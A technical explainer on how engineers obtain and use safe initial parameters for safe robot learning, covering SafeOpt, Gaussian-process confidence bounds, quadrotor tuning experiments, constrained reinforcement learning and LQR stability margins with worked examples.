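# Safe starting points for robot learning from simulators and expert knowledge

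## What a safe starting point is and why a learning robot needs one

A safe starting point is a policy, or a set of controller parameters, that engineers believe will keep a real robot within its safety limits before the robot has learned anything. Algorithms that improve a robot by trial and error on its own hardware usually need one because they choose each trial based on earlier trials, and there are none before the first. Engineers get the starting point from a simulator, from what they already know about the machine, or from both.

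A small quadrotor shows what is at stake. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 by flying it. The controller takes the position error $e$ (target minus actual position) and the velocity error $\dot{e}$, and converts them into a commanded acceleration $u$,

$$u = \frac{e}{\tau^2} + \frac{2\zeta\,\dot{e}}{\tau},$$

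and leaves two numbers to tune, a time constant $\tau$ and a damping ratio $\zeta$. In each trial the drone had five seconds to shift its position by one metre. Tuning began at $\tau = 0.9$, and smaller values make the drone respond more aggressively. When the only limit concerned tracking error, the algorithm came to classify time constants as low as 0.3 as safe. (By the formula, going from 0.9 to 0.3 multiplies the gain on position error by nine.) High gains amplify measurement noise, and the team abandoned the run after the first serious crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 rad/s on angular velocity, since fast rotation is a sign of oscillation, and the algorithm stopped expanding its search before it crossed that limit.

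Researchers have since moved from tuning two gains to training whole neural networks. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) started with a policy from a simulator and trained it further on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to steer past three tyres to a goal. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety constraint throughout training and ended with roughly twice the reward of the starting policy.

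In both experiments, a *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot measures to the command it sends, and the *parameters* are the numbers inside that rule. An *episode* is one trial, from an initial state until the robot stops and resets. The *reward* scores how well the task went. A *safety constraint* is a limit on some measured quantity, which researchers often write as $g(a) \geq 0$, where $a$ stands for the parameters. For the drone's rotation limit, $g(a) = 0.5 - \max_k|\omega_k|$, where $\omega_k$ is the angular velocity at time step $k$. The value of $g$ is the safety margin, so 0.1 means that the drone's fastest rotation was 0.1 rad/s below the limit. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) likewise uses the smallest margin along the whole trajectory, so violating the constraint at any instant makes the trial unsafe.

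### The circularity

Nobody knows $g$ before the trials begin. If engineers did, they could delete the unsafe parameters from the list and optimize over the rest. They can learn $g$ only by running parameters on the robot and measuring the results. Since they may run only safe parameters, they need a policy that is already safe to start collecting data.

Safe-exploration papers usually break this circle by assuming that some safe parameters are already known. The algorithm starts with these parameters, often a single choice, as its *initial safe set*, S0. In robotics, Baumann and colleagues write, they can often come "from a simulation or domain knowledge". Berkenkamp and colleagues used nearly the same sentence five years earlier and warned that such parameters may perform poorly. Neither sentence comes with a procedure for finding them, yet Berkenkamp and colleagues' safety theorem assumes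 that S0 is not empty and that everything in it satisfies every constraint. In the version of the algorithm they tested in flight, S0 also stays in the safe set permanently, whatever later measurements show.

Some algorithms tolerate an unsafe start. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under their update rule the constraint violation of an unsafe initial policy shrinks, with high probability, towards a residue that depends on estimation error. This is useful in a simulator, where they trained policies for a humanoid and a drone, but on hardware the robot would run unsafe trials while the violation shrinks. For illustration, if each update removed 1% of the remaining violation and the residue were negligible, 37% of the original violation would remain after 100 updates, and every update needs its own batch of episodes.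 Real attempts also use up equipment and human supervision, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, and a failure can leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan.

### Predicting the safety of untried parameters

Even with S0 in hand, a robot could never leave it without some way to predict the safety of parameters nobody has tried. The usual tool for tuning a few parameters is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. After $n$ trials with measured margins $\mathbf{y}_n$, its prediction for a candidate $a$ (taking zero as the guess before any data) is

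$$\mu_n(a) = \mathbf{k}_n(a)\,(\mathbf{K}_n + s^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}_n.$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_n(a)$ lists how similar the candidate is to each tested setting, $\mathbf{K}_n$ contains the similarities among the tested settings, $s^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past measurements. A second formula gives the standard deviation $\sigma_n(a)$, which is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

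Prediction and uncertainty together yield a *confidence bound*, a limit that the true value respects with a stated probability if the model's assumptions hold:

$$\ell_n(a) = \mu_n(a) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_n(a).$$

The factor $\sqrt{\beta}$ controls how cautious the algorithm is. Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2 when they tuned a simpler, linear controller on the same drone. The algorithm counts a candidate as safe only if $\ell_n(a) \geq 0$ for every constraint. Suppose the factor is 2 and the predicted margin for a constraint is 0.08 rad/s. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the lower bound is 0.02 and the candidate passes. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the bound is −0.02 and the candidate fails.

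### Three uses of prior knowledge

Engineers can use what they already know in this process to choose the first parameters to run, to set a prior for the statistical model, or to design a fallback policy. An error in that knowledge causes different harm in each case.

If the first parameters are wrong, the first trial is unsafe, and there is no earlier data from the robot that could have revealed the problem. The margin for error may be small. With the linear controller's starting gains, the robot flew stably but poorly, and Berkenkamp and colleagues report that decreasing the gains further led to instability.

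A flawed statistical prior can cause no harm in the first trial but make a later one dangerous. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that even an inaccurate model of the robot could improve the Gaussian process's initial guess about performance, with the process's own uncertainty accounting for the inaccuracy. For their flights, they also used prior knowledge to set the similarity measure, assuming that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter performance a great deal. If they had assumed a much smoother function than the real one, the confidence bounds would have been too narrow away from the data, and the algorithm could have approved a dangerous setting after several trials. More cautious assumptions require extra trials instead, and they found their settings for the nonlinear controller conservative in this way.

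A fallback policy is a cautious policy that takes control when the learning policy may become unsafe. Wendl and colleagues also used their simulator-trained policy as a fallback. If the fallback is bad, many episodes may pass without incident before the learning policy brings the robot to a state where it needs the fallback. Even a good fallback can take over too late if the algorithm underestimates how much cost the fallback will incur after taking over.

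A single simulator can supply the starting policy, the uncertainty estimate and the fallback. In the theory of Wendl and colleagues, the set of models that the algorithm initially treats as plausible is also centred on the simulator's dynamics. One wrong friction coefficient in the simulator could therefore spoil all three.

### Where the simulator and the robot differ

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how the simulator and the physical robot respond to the same actions. Wendl and colleagues formalize it as a known bound on how much the real dynamics can differ from the simulated ones for each state and action. This bound is hard to know because the gap has several physical sources.

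Friction and contact determine whether a foot grips or slides, and they are hard to observe. Gao and colleagues note that a camera image can reveal an object's shape but still leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain. Delay makes a controller react to a position the robot has already left. If the delay is 50 milliseconds, for example, a drone flying at 1.8 m/s moves nine centimetres before its controller reacts, and a high-gain controller responds forcefully to the outdated position error. Berkenkamp and colleagues had no model of the delays in their system or of the manufacturer's on-board controller. Wendl and colleagues faced delays in the car's actuators and in the motion-capture system that tracked it.

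Actuators have limits that a simple simulator may omit. When Berkenkamp and colleagues flew their drone around a circle at higher speeds, it reached its physical limits, lagged behind the moving target and traced a smaller circle than commanded. A simulator can also omit sensor noise, which helped make the small time constants dangerous in the crash experiment. Simulating perfect sensors would have made those settings look better than they were.

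One common response is *domain randomization*, which means training across many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as friction, mass and delay. The variations Mestres and colleagues chose give a fair idea of what engineers distrust in a simulator. For the humanoid, they varied contact friction, pushes on the base, and errors in the estimated centre of mass and joint angles. For the drone, they varied velocity, thrust, drag, command delay and the delay in the low-level controller's feedback.

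### Three meanings of "safe"

Tuning two gains treats a whole episode as one measurement. A reinforcement-learning policy picks a new action many times a second, and researchers often pose its safety problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*: a sequential decision problem that maximizes reward while expected accumulated cost stays within a budget. In symbols,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \leq d.$$

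Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. The cost $c$ might be 1 for every time step the robot spends in a forbidden zone, and $d$ is the *cost budget*. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps less weight.

A policy that meets this budget is safe in a much weaker sense than most people would expect. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks three levels of safety. At the strictest level, the robot never violates a constraint at any time in any trial. At the next level, it satisfies the constraint with at least a stated probability. The weakest level covers methods that only encourage safety, such as limits on expected cost.

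A guarantee of one kind does not imply the stricter ones. For example, if the budget is five forbidden time steps per episode, without discounting, a policy that spends exactly five steps in the forbidden zone every episode meets the budget but violates the constraint each time. A high probability of staying out of the zone does not even guarantee a low average. A policy that stays out in 99 of 100 episodes but spends 1,000 steps there in the remaining one averages ten steps per episode, which exceeds the budget.

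Mestres and colleagues show when a budget for unsafe steps also limits the probability of a violation. If the expected number of unsafe time steps per episode is at most $\delta$, then the probability of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$, because every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step. The budget therefore has to be well below one step per episode to give a useful limit. Discounting weakens the result because later violations count for less. With illustrative values of 500 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and a target of 1%, their formula guarantees only that the probability of a violation is at most about 30%. They still trained with discounted costs because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning.

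A probability of safety also has to be defined over some period. Brunke and colleagues define it for each time step, Mestres and colleagues for a whole episode, and Berkenkamp and colleagues, in their theorem, for the entire sequence of experiments. If each of 500 steps is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, for example, the chance of at least one violation in the episode is 39%. Similarly, a constant $\sqrt{\beta}$, like the 2 used in the drone experiments, bounds the chance of failure roughly per trial rather than over all trials. Wendl and colleagues combine two of the meanings by proving that, with high probability, the *expected* cost stays within budget in every episode. The actual cost of an individual episode can still exceed the budget, and they leave high-probability constraints on particular states to future work.

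Safety in the strict sense is hard to achieve. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard guarantees suit tasks in which one violation is catastrophic, but they require accurate models and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods with soft constraints need no explicit model because the agent learns about safety through experience. On a real robot, that experience can include the violations that a safe starting point is meant to prevent.

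Successful hardware runs are a different kind of evidence from these guarantees. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. For example, the drones flown by Mestres and colleagues avoided obstacles, but the training did not meet the conditions that their theorem places on step size and number of episodes.

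## How a learning algorithm expands from the starting point

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that begins with S0 and enlarges it as trial results come in. In this approach, called *safe Bayesian optimization*, the algorithm chooses each experiment from those that a statistical model predicts to be safe. The first tests used synthetic functions, film ratings, and recorded muscle responses to spinal stimulation in rats, not robots. In these tests, "safe" meant that performance stayed above a threshold.

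Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause applied the algorithm to a drone in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Their later version, SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), separates safety from performance, so a controller can score well on performance and still fail a safety limit.

Before the first trial, engineers supply a finite list of candidate parameters, the initial safe set S0, smoothness and noise assumptions for the Gaussian process, and a bound on how steeply the safety margin can change. After each trial, the algorithm updates the Gaussian process with the measured performance $f$ and the measured margin $g_i$ for each constraint. It then computes the lower confidence bound $\ell_n$ and an upper bound $u_n$ for each of these quantities at every candidate. In the version with the full proof, the algorithm also intersects each new interval with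 the previous ones, so the bounds can only tighten and a candidate once classified as safe remains so classified.

### Certifying a neighbour

A measurement at one setting reveals something about nearby settings only if the margin cannot change too abruptly. SafeOpt expresses this with a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on the slope of $g$:

$$|g(a) - g(a')| \leq L\,\|a - a'\|.$$

If the margin at $a$ is at least $\ell_n(a)$, the margin at $a'$ is at least $\ell_n(a) - L\|a-a'\|$. The algorithm certifies $a'$ as safe when this lower bound is at least zero, so it can certify every point within a distance $\ell_n(a)/L$ of $a$.

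For example, if the measured margin is 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the slope bound is 2, the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 and the algorithm certifies all parameters within a distance of 0.25. If the measured margin is only 0.15, the lower bound is 0.05 and the certified distance is 0.025. Reducing the margin to a quarter reduces the distance to a tenth, because the algorithm subtracts the uncertainty before dividing by the slope bound.

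| Measured margin | Lower bound | Certified distance | Distance if the upper bound were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 0.08 | −0.02 | none | 0.09 |

A starting point can thus be safe but too close to the limit to learn from. If the candidates are 0.05 apart, a certified distance of 0.025 includes no candidate other than the starting point. The robot can reduce the uncertainty by repeating the same trial, but even with none left, a margin of 0.15 certifies a distance of only 0.075.

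When there are several constraints, a neighbour must pass the test for each one. From a single starting point, the constraint with the smallest ratio of lower bound to slope limits how far the algorithm can move. If a drone easily meets its tracking constraint but rotates at almost the maximum permitted speed, the algorithm can therefore barely change its initial gains.

### Choosing the next trial

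The safe set usually contains more candidates than the robot has time to try. SafeOpt considers two groups within it. The *potential maximizers*, $M_n$, are the safe candidates that could still turn out to be the best:

$$M_n = \Big\{a \in S_n : u_n^f(a) \geq \max_{a' \in S_n} \ell_n^f(a')\Big\},$$

where $S_n$ is the current safe set and the superscript $f$ marks the bounds on performance. Suppose candidate A's performance lies between 0.4 and 0.6, B's between 0.3 and 0.9, and C's between 0.1 and 0.35. C cannot be the best, because even its upper bound is below A's lower bound, so only A and B are potential maximizers.

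The *potential expanders*, $G_n$, are safe candidates that might help to certify new ones. For each safe candidate, the algorithm temporarily assumes that the true margin equals the upper bound. The candidate is an expander if some uncertified neighbour would then pass the slope test for at least one constraint. In the first row of the table, the certified distance is 0.25 and the optimistic distance is 0.35, so the starting point is an expander if any candidate lies between those two distances from it.

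From both groups together, SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest interval,

$$a_n = \arg\max_{a \in G_n \cup M_n}\ \max_i\ \big[u_n^i(a) - \ell_n^i(a)\big],$$

where $i$ runs over the performance and all the safety margins. The robot runs $a_n$, and the cycle begins again. Engineers can stop when the widest remaining interval is narrower than the accuracy they need. They then choose the safe candidate with the highest lower bound on performance.

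Testing expanders can help the algorithm find better candidates, even if the expanders themselves perform poorly. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the certified candidate with the highest upper bound on performance. On 100 synthetic functions, with 100 random safe starts each, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value. The simpler rule sometimes left poorly performing candidates at the edge of the safe set untested and got stuck at a local optimum. Expansion uses up trials, though. In the 2021 journal version of their work, Berkenkamp and colleagues point to a successor that learns about a candidate's safety only when this is necessary to improve performance.

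### How far the expansion can go

Testing each newly certified candidate can certify others, but the steps usually shrink as the margin decreases. Suppose the true margin is 0.6 at the starting point and falls by 1 for every unit increase in a parameter, so the true safety limit is 0.6 away. With an uncertainty of 0.1 and a slope bound of 2, the first trial certifies parameter values up to 0.25 away. The margin there is 0.35, so a second trial certifies another 0.125, extending the range to 0.375. The next trial extends it to about 0.44, and the sequence approaches 0.5 without passing it.

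The last stretch, from 0.5 to 0.6, is safe, but the algorithm can't reach it because the margin there is smaller than the uncertainty. More precise measurements would let it expand further. A lower slope bound would let it reach the same end point in fewer steps. With a finite list of candidates, however, the expansion stops as soon as the certified distance is less than the gap to the next candidate.

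Sui and colleagues use this process to define the benchmark for their theory. Let $\epsilon$ be the accuracy to which the algorithm can learn the margin. The *reachable set*, $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$, is built by starting with S0 and repeatedly adding every candidate that passes the slope test with $g(a) - \epsilon$ in place of the lower bound, until no more can be added. The benchmark, $f^*_\epsilon$, is the best performance within this set. The best safe controller overall may lie outside it, for instance in a safe region that unsafe parameters separate from S0.

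### Working without a slope bound

Engineers rarely know $L$ for a real robot. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that a wrong value can make the search overcautious or lead to unsafe trials, and on the drone they did without one. Their practical safe set is

$$S_n = S_0 \cup \big\{a : \ell_n^i(a) \geq 0 \text{ for every constraint } i\big\}.$$

The algorithm now certifies settings as safe using only the Gaussian process's lower bound, but the similarity measure (the *kernel*) still contains an assumption about slope. The kernel's lengthscale sets how far apart two settings can be before a measurement at one reveals little about the other, and its prior standard deviation sets how large the function's values are likely to be. A short lengthscale or a large prior standard deviation allows steeper functions.

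A thin margin also limits how far the algorithm can expand. Consider the drone's kernel with a lengthscale of 0.05, an assumed prior standard deviation of 0.3, a factor $\sqrt{\beta}$ of 2 and, for simplicity, one noise-free measurement. With a margin of 0.6, the algorithm can certify settings up to about 0.031 from the measured point, but with a margin of 0.15, only up to about 0.008. The 10,000 candidate pairs of gains in the first drone experiment were about 0.007 apart along each axis, so with the smaller margin the algorithm would have certified only the nearest neighbours.

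Finding expanders takes more computing without $L$. To test a safe candidate, the algorithm adds an imaginary measurement equal to the candidate's upper bound, recomputes the Gaussian process and checks whether any new candidate would then count as safe. To save time, Berkenkamp and colleagues check only candidates that are more uncertain than every potential maximizer, starting with the most uncertain and stopping at the first expander.

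The safety proof still holds after this change, under the same conditions on the start, the functions, the noise and $\beta$. The proof that the algorithm eventually explores the whole reachable set is harder to extend, and Berkenkamp and colleagues leave that question open.

### The guarantee and its conditions

For SafeOpt-MC with a slope bound, the theorem contains two statements that hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, where engineers choose $\delta$:

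- Every trial satisfies every constraint: $g_i(a_n) \geq 0$ for all $n$ and $i$.
- After at most $n^*$ trials, the algorithm's recommended parameters perform within $\epsilon$ of the benchmark $f^*_\epsilon$.

Several demanding conditions must hold. S0 must contain at least one setting, and every setting in it must truly satisfy every constraint. The measurement noise must average zero, and large errors must be at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution of known width $\sigma$ (the original SafeOpt theorem requires a hard bound on the noise). The slope bound must be correct. Finally, engineers must know an upper bound $B$ on the complexity of the performance and margin functions, measured by the kernel's norm. This norm is large for a function that varies a great deal over distances the kernel treats as short.

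These quantities determine how cautious the algorithm has to be:

$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_{(n-1)(q+1)} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $q$ is the number of safety constraints, and $\gamma$ is the most information that the given number of measurements could reveal about the functions. The probability $1-\delta$ is over the measurement noise. The functions are fixed and can be any that satisfy the bound $B$, even ones chosen by an adversary.

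Engineers have to choose the kernel before the experiments begin. Refitting it to the incoming data is common in other uses of Gaussian processes, but Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided it because the resulting bounds might no longer contain the true function.

The second statement offers little practical help in planning experiments. The theorem defines $n^*$ as the smallest whole number for which

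$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\,\gamma_{(q+1)n^*}} \geq \frac{C_1\,\big(|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})},$$

where $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of candidates that would be reachable with perfect measurements. With illustrative values of 0.1 for both $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$, and 1,000 reachable candidates, the right-hand side is about 174,000. Even if $\beta\gamma$ were only 1, the theorem would need that many trials. Drones and other robots have improved after a few dozen, so the bound is far too loose to predict how long tuning takes.

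A more serious practical problem is that implementations have not used the $\beta_n$ that the safety statement requires. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the formula for $\beta_n$ with a rule of thumb. The drone experiments multiplied the standard deviation by 2, and the GoSafe experiments by 3. Such choices can work well, but the safety guarantee no longer applies.

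Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a synthetic function, each time from a random starting point that was truly safe. They used a multiplier of 2 and a slope bound 10% above the steepest slope they had measured. In 2,862 runs, the algorithm tried at least one unsafe input. The function had a norm of 10, so the theorem would have required a multiplier above 10. The result shows that a safe start and a correct slope bound are not enough to ensure safety if the confidence intervals are too narrow. It does not give a failure rate for drones, whose functions may be much better behaved.

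The same researchers propose two repairs. The first computes a valid multiplier from the data. This restores the guarantee but still requires a bound on the norm, which they consider very difficult to derive from what engineers usually know. The second, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), bases safety only on the slope bound and a hard limit on measurement error. In the first row of the table, if 0.1 is the largest possible error and 2 the steepest possible slope, the certified distance of 0.25 follows by arithmetic alone. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to help choose among settings that have already passed this safety check.

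A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), suggests obtaining the slope bound from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. Estimating it on the robot would bring back the original circularity, because those trials would also have to be safe. The simulator may therefore supply both the starting point and the slope bound, and an error in the bound can undermine the guarantee.

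### The drone experiments

The main robot evidence for SafeOpt comes from the flights that Berkenkamp and colleagues reported in 2015 and 2016. All of them tuned two parameters of a position controller. The first controller was linear and computed the desired pitch angle as

$$u = k_1(x - r) + k_2\,\dot{x},$$

where $x$ is the position, $r$ the target and $\dot{x}$ the velocity. The second was the nonlinear controller with parameters $\tau$ and $\zeta$.

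| Task | Parameters and start | Safety limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m step, linear controller | $(k_1, k_2) = (-0.4, -0.4)$ | Performance not much worse than at the start | 30 trials, no violation |
| 1 m step, nonlinear controller | $(\tau, \zeta) = (0.9, 0.8)$ | Performance only | Serious crash, run abandoned |
| Same step, second attempt | $(\tau, \zeta) = (0.9, 0.8)$ | Performance, and rotation of at most 0.5 rad/s | Search stopped before a violation |
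| Circle of 1 m radius at 1 m/s | $\tau$ too large to track well | Average (root-mean-square) tracking error of at most 0.2 m, same rotation limit | No violation |
| Same circle, faster | Data from the 1 m/s flights | Same limits | Safe up to 1.8 m/s |

The team gives the starting values without saying how it found them. It had no model of the on-board controller and the delays, so it could not compute good gains directly. For the linear controller, the team deliberately included positive gains in the search range, which were certain to cause a crash. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where its model was most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable.

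SafeOpt placed its first three trials close together near the starting gains. Once it had established a safe region, it sampled more widely to enlarge that region, then returned to the most promising part for finer adjustments. The tuned controller moved quickly and smoothly to the target, but the team shows the improvement as flight paths and gives no percentage.

In the first experiment, "no violation" means only that the drone stayed within the performance limit, since there was no other limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues argued that an unstable drone would score badly over a long enough flight, so a performance limit would probably exclude it. This worked for the linear controller, whose score also penalized rotation and control effort. The nonlinear controller's score depended only on position error, so the same kind of limit could not prevent the crash. With the rotation limit in place,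 the search moved towards higher damping, which allowed somewhat smaller time constants without excessive rotation.

The circle flights show how data from an easy task can provide a start for a harder one. Berkenkamp and colleagues added flying speed as an input to the Gaussian process, so that results at one speed informed predictions at similar speeds. They then repeatedly chose the highest speed for which the model had already identified safe parameters. At 1 m/s a small time constant worked best, but at higher speeds such aggressive control became unsafe and the best settings had lower gains. The guarantee for this method requires at least one known safe setting for every speed the drone encounters. If a speed has none, the algorithm has to stop and request expert input.

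SafeOpt has since worked on industrial hardware. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) tuned a precision motion system that positions its load to less than a micrometre. They report 30% better tracking than another safe-learning algorithm and an improvement over the manufacturer's automatic tuner. They also replaced the search through a fixed list of candidates with numerical optimization, which reduced computation by a factor of seven. This matters because the list grows quickly with the number of parameters. At 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 combinations and four give 100 million. The new method still needs safe settings to start from, as did the simulator-trained race car of 2026, although the car's neural network had far too many parameters for SafeOpt.

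### What makes a usable starting point

Above all, the starting parameters must be safe on the real robot, because SafeOpt does not check this before the first trial. The algorithm always keeps these parameters, S0, in its practical safe set, so it may try an unsafe starting point again.

The starting point also needs a margin that is large compared with the measurement noise. For the linear controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the performance limit cannot equal the starting controller's performance, because the algorithm could then never certify a neighbour. They therefore offset the limit by 5% of the initial cost.

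The drone's rotation limit left little room of this kind. The one-metre step is difficult to fly with a peak rotation below 0.4 rad/s, so the margin to the limit of 0.5 was typically less than 0.1. The team assumed a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.25. With these values, a multiplier of 2 and a measured margin of 0.1, the lower bound after one trial would be about −0.1. The starting point would then fail the algorithm's test and remain available only because it belongs to S0. It would take five identical results at the same setting to raise the bound above zero. A margin that looks adequate to an engineer can therefore be too small for the algorithm, although these figures are calculated from the published settings and the actual flights may have gone differently.

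Finally, the algorithm must be able to reach good parameters from the starting point. A comfortable margin is of little use if the region around that point contains only sluggish controllers. Supplying more than one safe setting can help. By the definition of the reachable set, adding a safe setting to S0 never shrinks that set, and a second setting in a different region may let the algorithm reach parameters that it could not reach from the first. Each added setting must be safe, however, because a single unsafe member of S0 violates the theorem's first condition.

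## Deriving starting parameters from expert knowledge

Engineers can derive starting parameters from a rough model of the robot, from the controller it already runs, or from a person who knows how to do the task. Whichever they choose, they first have to decide what the robot must not do.

### Turning hazards into limits

Each hazard needs a quantity the robot can measure during a trial, and a limit on that quantity. For an obstacle, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the robot's smallest distance from it over the whole trajectory. Oscillation is harder to reduce to one number, and Zagorowska and colleagues did so in two ways. In a simulated screw drive, they measured whether successive peaks of the response grew or shrank. On their real positioning stage, they limited the strongest component of the velocity error between 140 and 1,250 Hz, with a limit that depended on how far the stage had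 to move.

For a robot arm, the list might look like this (the limits are illustrative):

| Hazard | Measurement in each trial | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Smallest distance to an obstacle, $D$ | $D - 0.05$ m |
| Oscillation | Strongest high-frequency velocity error, $V$ | $V_{\max} - V$ |
| Saturation | Highest torque command as a share of the motor's maximum, $T$ | $0.8 - T$ |
| Overheating | Highest motor temperature, $\Theta$ | $70\,°\mathrm{C} - \Theta$ |
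| Leaving the workspace | Furthest reach, $R$ | $0.6\ \mathrm{m} - R$ |

A hazard missing from the list gets no protection, as the drone crash showed when the only limit concerned tracking error.

The limits also need a margin for what the robot does between detecting a problem and stopping. Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the monitoring software takes 0.1 s to react and the brakes slow the arm at 2 m/s². The arm travels 5 cm before braking starts and another 6.25 cm before it stops, so a clearance of 5 cm is far too small. At 0.25 m/s, the total falls to about 4 cm. This is a good reason to cap speed, torque and workspace in the first trials, in software that the learning algorithm cannot change.

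### Gains from a linearized model

With the limits in place, the engineer needs gains that respect them. One of the clearest robot examples comes from Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*. Their robot arm, which had seven joints, balanced a pole by accelerating its hand. If $\psi$ is the pole's angle from vertical, $r$ the distance from the pivot to its centre of mass, $g$ gravity and $u$ the hand's acceleration, the pole obeys (leaving out a small friction term)

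$$\ddot{\psi} = \frac{g\sin\psi - u\cos\psi}{r} \approx \frac{g\psi - u}{r}.$$

The approximation holds near upright and makes the model linear. An engineer can write it down after measuring the pole.

The model also shows that a protective cap on acceleration can cause a failure. To push a pole leaning at angle $\psi$ back up, the hand must accelerate at more than $g\tan\psi$. If the software capped acceleration at 3 m/s², the arm could not recover a pole at rest that leaned more than about 17 degrees.

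To get from the model to gains, the team used a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the controller that minimizes a quadratic cost for a linear model. In continuous time, the model is $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where the state $x$ contains the pole's angle and the hand's position, plus their velocities. The cost is

$$J = \int_0^\infty \big(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\big)\,dt.$$

The engineer chooses the matrix $Q$ to penalize deviations and $R$ to penalize control effort. The best controller is $u = Fx$ with

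$$F = -R^{-1}B^\top X, \qquad A^\top X + XA + Q - XBR^{-1}B^\top X = 0.$$

Standard software quickly solves the second equation for $X$. Increasing $R$ relative to $Q$ makes the commands gentler, which usually suits a first trial. Marco and colleagues wanted calm motion, so they penalized velocities more heavily than positions.

### What the stability margins cover

LQR has a reputation for robustness because its gains tolerate certain errors in the model. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (Kashyap and Lessard, 2023) restates the classical result. The loop stays stable if the actuator is anywhere from just over half as strong as the model assumes to arbitrarily stronger (the *gain margin*). Alternatively, it stays stable if the response lags by up to 60 degrees of an oscillation cycle at every frequency (the *phase margin*).

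Each margin assumes that the other quantity is correct. For a single actuator whose strength is off by a factor $m$ and whose response lags by an angle $\varphi$, the condition in their paper reduces to

$$m\cos\varphi > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If a worn motor delivers 60% of the expected force, for example, the guarantee covers a lag of only about 34 degrees.

The result also assumes that the controller acts continuously, measures the entire state and has an otherwise correct linear model. Kashyap and Lessard note that the guarantees are generally weaker in discrete time, which is how every digital controller operates. On a robot with several motors, the margins hold for each motor only if $R$ penalizes each motor's effort separately. Otherwise, in some systems, an arbitrarily small error in one channel destabilizes the loop.

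A more aggressive controller usually tolerates less delay, even with the same textbook phase margin, because higher gains tend to raise the loop's critical frequency. A delay of $d$ seconds makes an oscillation at $\omega$ radians per second lag by $\omega d$ radians. At a critical frequency of 20 rad/s, a delay of 52 milliseconds therefore uses up a 60-degree margin (about 1.05 radians). At 100 rad/s, about 10 milliseconds is enough.

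### A worked example with delay

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose the error $x$ of one robot joint obeys

$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-d),$$

where $k$ is the gain and $d$ is the total delay between a change in the error and the motor's response to it. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) lists communication, computation and physical transport as sources of such delay.

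In a simulator without delay, the error shrinks as $e^{-kt}$, so a larger gain $k$ always looks better. LQR theory does not rule out a large $k$ either, because $u = -kx$ is the optimal controller for the model $x' = u$ and the cost $k^2x^2 + u^2$, whatever the value of $k$.

To see what delay changes, try a solution of the form $x = e^{\lambda t}$. It satisfies the equation if

$$\lambda = -k e^{-\lambda d}.$$

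Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives two thresholds from this condition with elementary mathematics. At the edge of instability, the error oscillates without growing or shrinking, so $\lambda = i\omega$. Substituting this value gives $\omega = k$ and $\omega d = \pi/2$. The loop is therefore stable only if

$$k < \frac{\pi}{2d}.$$

For a smooth decay at rate $a$, set $\lambda = -a$, which gives $k = a e^{-ad}$. The right-hand side is largest at $a = 1/d$, where it equals $1/(ed)$. The fastest decay therefore occurs at

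$$k = \frac{1}{ed}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{d}.$$

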